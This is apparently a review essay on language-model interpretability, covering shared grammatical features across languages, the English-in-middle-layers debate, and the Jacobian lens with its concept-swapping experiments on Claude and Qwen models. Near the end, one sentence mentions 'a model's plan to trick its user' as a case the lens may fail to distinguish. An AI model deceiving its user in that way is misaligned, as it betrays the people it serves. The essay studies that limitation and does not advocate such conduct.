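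The evidence for causal effects is reasonable for politeness but weak for the two grammatical properties, past tense and linking verbs, although Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features they tested have clear causal effects. The 4-point difference from removing past tense amounts to two runs out of 50. Removing the simile units had less effect than removing random ones. Several units may contribute to a property, as Jing and colleagues suggest, but changing up to four units together added little effect for simile and politeness.

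### Grammar shared across languages

A model could represent plural with one unit shared across languages or with a separate unit for each language. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied this in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained a probe at the middle layer for each combination of grammatical property and language. They then used gradients to estimate which 32 dictionary units most influenced each probe, and compared these units across languages.

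The overlap was as high as 50%, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both lists. At 50%, two lists of 32 have about 21 units in common. One unit was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The degree of sharing was similar in both models, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared grammatical features.

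When Brinkmann and colleagues removed all units that were influential in at least two languages, the probes' accuracy in Llama fell to an average of 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these units lowered it to 64%, so most of the information the probes use is in a small group of units.

That experiment only measures effects on the probes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the model's own output. They changed one shared unit per property while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing the tense unit, for example, should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. A single unit was often enough to change the property, and other grammatical properties rarely changed. This is much better evidence for a causal grammatical feature than the past-tense result in *LinguaLens*. But the experimenters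 had to tune the strength of the change for each property and language, some interventions failed, and some produced broken text. Some units with a large effect on a probe also had no similar effect on the translation.

The dictionary may exaggerate the overlap between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it mostly on English text, so if the model had a separate feature for Turkish plurals, the dictionary could easily miss it and represent Turkish text with the features it did learn. They checked that the dictionary reconstructed activations well in other languages, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

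Jing and colleagues found a different pattern in English and Chinese, which shared more units for meaning and conversational use than for word forms and sentence structure. Chinese verbs don't change form for tense or number, so the features paired across the two languages have similar functions without being the same grammatical property. The comparison also included only two pairs of features for word forms. A model may well use the same plural feature for French and German and still handle Chinese differently, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

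### English words in the middle layers

Language models might share representations of meaning across languages, as well as grammar. In 2024, Wendler and others tested whether LLaMA-2 passes through English even when neither the input nor the output is English. They gave the model tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese and applied the unembedding matrix to the activations after each layer. According to *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), the intermediate activations often correspond to English tokens before they shift to the target language in later layers.

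One interpretation is that the model translates the word into English, processes it in that language, and translates the result. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites this and later findings as evidence of internal "English-thinking". Wendler and others themselves preferred a weaker interpretation, that the middle layers contain concepts closer to English than to other languages.

A concept that belongs to no language could look like English. For example, suppose the first coordinate represents the concept of a flower, the second represents the output language, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.6) for "fleur".

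| Activation | Score of "flower" | Score of "fleur" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, concept only: (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Later layer, with French added: (3, 2) | 3.0 | 3.6 |

In the middle layer, the top word is "flower", although the activation contains no information about language. The English word ranks first because its output vector is closest to the concept, which is plausible for a model trained mostly on English.

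### Changing the operation, the word and the language separately

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The correct answers are "large", "grand" and "大". Units for smallness and for opposites were active for all three prompts, and together they activated units for largeness. Other units tracked the language of the prompt and helped determine the language of the answer.

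They then changed one part at a time:

- **Operation:** they replaced the units for opposites with units for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- **Word:** they replaced the units for "small" with units for "hot", and the model answered with the equivalent of "cold".
- **Language:** they replaced the units for the prompt's language with those for another language, and the model gave the same answer in that language.

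The substitute units for the operation and the word came from English prompts, but they worked in all three languages. This is strong evidence that the model can combine operation, word and language freely. Dumas and others reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using activation patching. *Separating Syntax from Language* describes their result as showing that language and concept can be changed independently. However, the antonym experiments cover only a few short prompts and don't establish that the parts separate as cleanly in longer texts.

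They also don't rule out the possibility that the model's middle layers work in English. Units from an English prompt would also work in a French one if the model first translated the French into English. The units for smallness and opposites are better evidence against literal translation, because they respond to those ideas in several languages rather than to English words in particular. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared units connect more directly to English answers than to answers in other languages, which depend more on additional units for the language, much as "fleur" needed the second coordinate in the example.

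### What each account predicts

The English-centred and language-neutral accounts agree about many experiments, so the useful tests are those on which they differ.

| Test | If the middle layers contain English words | If they contain shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what is specific to English while the model translates from French to Chinese | The translation gets worse | The translation hardly changes |
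| Translate the French "batte" (a baseball bat) into Chinese | The model sometimes names the animal, because English uses one word for both | The model keeps the two meanings apart |
| Apply the unembedding in the middle layers | English words | Words from whichever language lies closest, often English |

The evidence from Wendler and others concerns only the last row, where both accounts allow English words. Wong and colleagues removed the units they identified as English, and very little changed. This fits the shared-concepts account, but their method may not have found the right units. The first two tests would be more decisive.

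I think the evidence best fits a position between the two, in which the middle layers represent concepts but the model's training languages shape how those concepts are arranged. Brinkmann and colleagues take this view, and *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar account, in which closeness to English comes from a bias in the concept space and not from translation. On this account, a model trained mostly on another language should lean towards that language. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and others in which models with additional training in Japanese used both Japanese and English in their intermediate layers.

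*Double Trouble* (2026) tests the effect of training languages more directly by comparing English-only models with models that also learned a second language. The researchers aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. In all 32 comparisons, learning a second language moved the English concepts more than retraining an English-only model from a different random start did. A strictly neutral space would not depend on the second language in this way, and English does not seem to provide a fixed framework that other languages join.

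Similarity measurements are less informative. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, activations for languages with plenty of training data were more similar to those for English. The model could be reasoning in something close to English, but because the comparison used English as its reference, well-learned languages could equally be converging on a shared space.

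Intermediate layers can represent meaning in a form shared across languages and still encode which language the text is in. The full title of *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* ends with the answer "Everywhere", although the paper starts from the expectation that a classifier will identify the language less well in intermediate layers than at either end. If language and meaning lie along different directions, a probe can identify the language at every layer while the meaning remains shared.

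Most tests of shared meaning use single words, where meaning is relatively easy to separate from language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which follows how shared concept spaces develop during training, cautions that these spaces may behave differently in sentence translation, open-ended writing or reasoning.

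## The Jacobian lens: intermediate concepts the model can put into words

Researchers used the logit lens to read the English words in LLaMA-2's middle layers. It applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation. This takes little compute, but it relies on a middle layer storing a concept along the same direction as the last layer. Where the directions differ, the logit lens gives the wrong word or a meaningless fragment.

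Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced that assumption with a measurement of how each layer's activations affect the model's later output. They used this method, the Jacobian lens, to look for concepts that Claude models use to reach an answer without writing them down, then swapped those concepts for others to see whether the answer changed.

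### One direction per word

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, the entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final activation changes when coordinate j of an earlier activation rises slightly. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute an average Jacobian:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The average covers 1,000 texts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words the model might produce much later. For an activation h at layer ℓ, the lens then gives

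softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

For example, suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant", and the later layers on average swap the two coordinates. For the activation (0, 3), the logit lens scores "ant" at 3 and "spider" at 0. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by J(ℓ), which gives (3, 0), so its top-ranked word is "spider", the word this activation tends to make the model output.

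Each token also has a direction at each layer, v = J(ℓ)ᵀu, where u is the token's unembedding vector. In the example, the direction for "spider" is (0, 1). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes v as the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts.

Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its use in any one of them. In a question about legs, an activation that represents a spider raises the score of "8". It doesn't do this in most other texts, so the average should mainly keep its effect on the scores of "spider" and related words.

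Averaging also discards a lot of information, because later layers respond differently to different texts and many of the effects cancel. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested the averaged map on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Across 39 layers, it predicted the model's top next token only 2% of the time, but it still recovered "Italy" from a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), each token's direction is a mixture of the patterns to which later layers respond coherently. Each pattern is weighted by how strong the response is and how well it matches the token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes computing the lens only from the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians and treating the rest as noise.

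A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output best of the three, but this makes it worse at finding intermediate steps. On a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers by way of "Mars" and then "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 of 100 onwards, while the Jacobian lens gives "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and larger on rhymes, multilingual prompts and arithmetic.

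### The J-space and the swap

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the lens directions can usually add up to any activation in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few lens directions, usually at most 25, can produce without negative multiples. An algorithm picks the directions that best rebuild a given activation, much as a sparse autoencoder picks units from its dictionary, except that each direction already has a word as its label. The J-space part of the activations never explained more than 10% of their variance.

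To replace one concept with another, they work out how much of each concept's direction the activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If V is a matrix with the two directions as its columns, the amounts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. With c′ for the same two amounts in the opposite order, the new activation is

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 0, −1). It contains 2 of "spider" and 0 of "ant". (A plain reading along the "ant" direction would give 1.2, but only because the directions overlap.)

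| Activation | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, 0, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| After the swap: (1.2, 1.6, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| After a swap at double strength: (0.4, 3.2, −1) | −2 | 4 |

The third coordinate stays the same because neither direction extends along it. A swap at normal strength only rearranges existing amounts, although one at double strength overshoots them. The normal swap is therefore gentler than clamping a dictionary unit to ten times its maximum.

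### Changing an unspoken step

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the experimenters swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The new answer became the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using the other two lenses' directions worked substantially less often.

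The direction for "ant" might already partly encode "6", in which case the model would not need to work out the number of legs. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, starting at different layers. Swapping the concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has, similar to the two steps that attribution graphs suggested for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

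The swaps also work on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" appeared in the lens before Claude began the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the lens changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme was influencing earlier words.

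If the model's representation of "France" is general-purpose, the same swap should work across different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was barely present in the lens, perhaps because the model represents small numbers along directions that don't match the words for them.

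*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) explains why a transplanted message that changes a model's answer can be misleading. Suppose that in one story Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenters copy a message about the football from the second story into the first and ask where the ball is. If the message contains only the fact that Bill has the ball, the model should answer "hospital". If it contains the ball's location, the model will answer "kitchen". In a small model that He and Wu built for this test, the answer was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97% of cases.

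They didn't test the J-space, but the country swaps address part of this concern. The direction for "China" is an average over many texts, so it can't contain a finished answer copied from another prompt. It could contain associations with Beijing, Chinese and Asia, but the model would still have to use the question to select among them.

### A small part with most of the effect

Other methods can also find a direction for an unspoken concept, and that direction may lie largely outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built such a direction, which they call a probe, for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept through different clues, then subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split each probe into a J-space part, made from 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's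 variance.

In a similar test, Claude silently picks an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The concept vectors for this test came from prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]", and their J-space part, made from 16 lens directions, held about 6% to 7% of the variance. The first column of results counts new items that became the most likely output, and the second counts new items that reached the top five.

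| What the experimenters swapped | Two-step questions | Naming an item |
|---|---|---|
| The two words' lens directions | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% | 0% |

In the last row, the experimenters kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values in the layers that followed. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, which suggests that the remainder had worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the old concept in place, and some of the drop from 28% to 6% may come from the old concept continuing to support the old answer.

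The naming result follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The two-step result is more informative because "ant" is never the output. It is also strong evidence of compactness, because swapping along two directions worked as well as swapping the 25-direction part of a probe. However, those two directions differ for every pair of concepts.

### Reporting Spanish and writing Spanish

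The same concept can affect one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
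| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the reports and inferences changed in essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection of foreign sentences stayed largely the same. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so the name's presence doesn't show whether the model is using it.

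The continuation result may seem to conflict with the previous section, where dictionary units switched Gemma's output language. The simplest explanation is that a model has one representation of a language for naming it or reasoning about it and another for writing in it. But the experiments used different models, and the swap did not change the passage's tokens, so Claude could still have used them to continue in Spanish.

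When Claude continues a text with fixed-width lines, it breaks them in about the right place, using a count of line length that earlier work found is represented along a curve. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the experimenters asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". So the model can use a count without putting it in the J-space, but puts it there when a question requires it.

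In a broader test, the experimenters removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, they kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical and find answers in a passage. It solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out the steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in the J-space.

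The Jacobian lens also finds English words when the model is working in another language. When the experimenters asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This shows that directions with English labels can control a Chinese answer, but it doesn't settle whether the middle layers use English or shared concepts. Wang and Reid found the Chinese token for Italy alongside the English word in Qwen, even when the prompt was in English.

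### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever a model's actual depth. Up to about layer 38, the lens produces mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, its top words name concepts related to the task and often stay the same over several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the top words switch to the next word of the output. On the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the result of each step appears in order, with 21 reaching first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 near the end.

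These bands fit the earlier picture of layers that process the input, build up meaning and then select a token. But the noise in the first band could come from the lens itself. Early layers are furthest from the output, so more of their effects cancel in the average. A concept could also be present there in a form that the lens can't detect.

Gurnee and colleagues located the first boundary in one experiment without using the lens. They mixed the starting vectors of two country names and inserted the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They then measured where the activation lay between the activations for the two unmixed names. As they changed the mixture, the activation moved gradually in early layers, but from around layer 38 it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. The model's processing changes at that depth, but a sharper choice between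 countries doesn't show that earlier layers lack concepts the model could name.

### What the lens can miss

A concept without a single-token name has no lens direction. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens, which derives a direction for a whole word from the average activation just before the model would output it. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with this lens changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, while swapping only the first tokens of the names did not. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped intermediate concepts and showed the answer too early.

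A second limitation is that the lens is defined by effects on outputs, so it would miss information in a form that rarely affects word choice in a consistent way. The count behind the line breaks may be an example. Wang and Reid make the stronger claim that the lens can't detect anything that isn't influencing the next token, such as a list of words the model is keeping for later. I think this goes too far, because the averaged Jacobian comes from other texts and includes effects on later tokens. A concept can therefore appear in the lens without affecting the current output, as "Spanish" did when Claude continued the passage.

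The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many separate brain processes draw on a small shared store of information. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces invited responses, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. They discuss consciousness, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the study's authors, in May and June 2026, and the study changed partly in response. Their commentary is therefore closer to a review than to an independent test.

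### Tests on open models

Anthropic released code for the lens, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. Wang and Reid rebuilt the main experiments for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Test | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions redirected by a swap | 54% to 70% | 52% |
| One swap applied to several kinds of question | 40% | 42% |
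| Swapped item reaches the top five when the model names its choice | 88% | 69% |
| Model reports a concept added to its activations | Most trials | None |

The swaps therefore aren't specific to Claude or to Anthropic's own code. Controls support this. Removing the lens direction of the concept in the question left 72% of Qwen's correct answers intact, while removing an unrelated word's direction left all of them. Removing ten active directions at once left 64%, compared with 97% for the directions of ten random tokens. The effect was much milder than the near-total failure in Claude, but the questions and layers differed.

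Wang and Reid also count the language experiment as a success, but they measured how often the language's name was readable, not whether swapping it changed the answer. In Qwen, the name was readable only when the task needed it. In Claude, it was readable in every task, and only its effect differed between tasks. The two models may therefore separate the tasks in different ways.

Other results did not replicate. Asking Qwen to bring a concept to mind had no measurable effect on the lens. Qwen also held an average of only 0.7 words from a list in readable form, or 2.0 by a different count. Wang and Reid compare this with about 25 for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 lens directions active at a time, but only about six words were readable when their lists contained unrelated words. Qwen still held fewer words than Claude, but the difference is smaller than the comparison suggests.

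Wang and Reid also tested Ouro-2.6B, which passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. Swapping a concept during the last three passes redirected 38% of answers, compared with 21% when they swapped it only during the second pass. In the failures, the new answer rose after the second pass, then fell as the original answer recovered. Later layers can evidently recompute a concept from the rest of the prompt, so an intervention at one depth may fail even if the model uses the concept.

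Another objection is that a list of concepts omits how they relate. A model's plan to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to trick the model, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space distinguishes such cases. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), using Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. They wrote sets of sentences in which the same person either acts or is acted on, and varied the word order and grammatical construction so that neither revealed the person's role.

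Linear probes identified the role almost perfectly from the full activation, but did worse from the J-space part than from a random subspace of the same size. The models therefore represent who did what to whom, but mostly outside the J-space. Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically damaged the handling of roles only in the larger Gemma model. The lack of such damage in the other two models is weaker evidence than the probe results, because Dawlah and colleagues removed the directions at a single layer, and later layers may have restored them.
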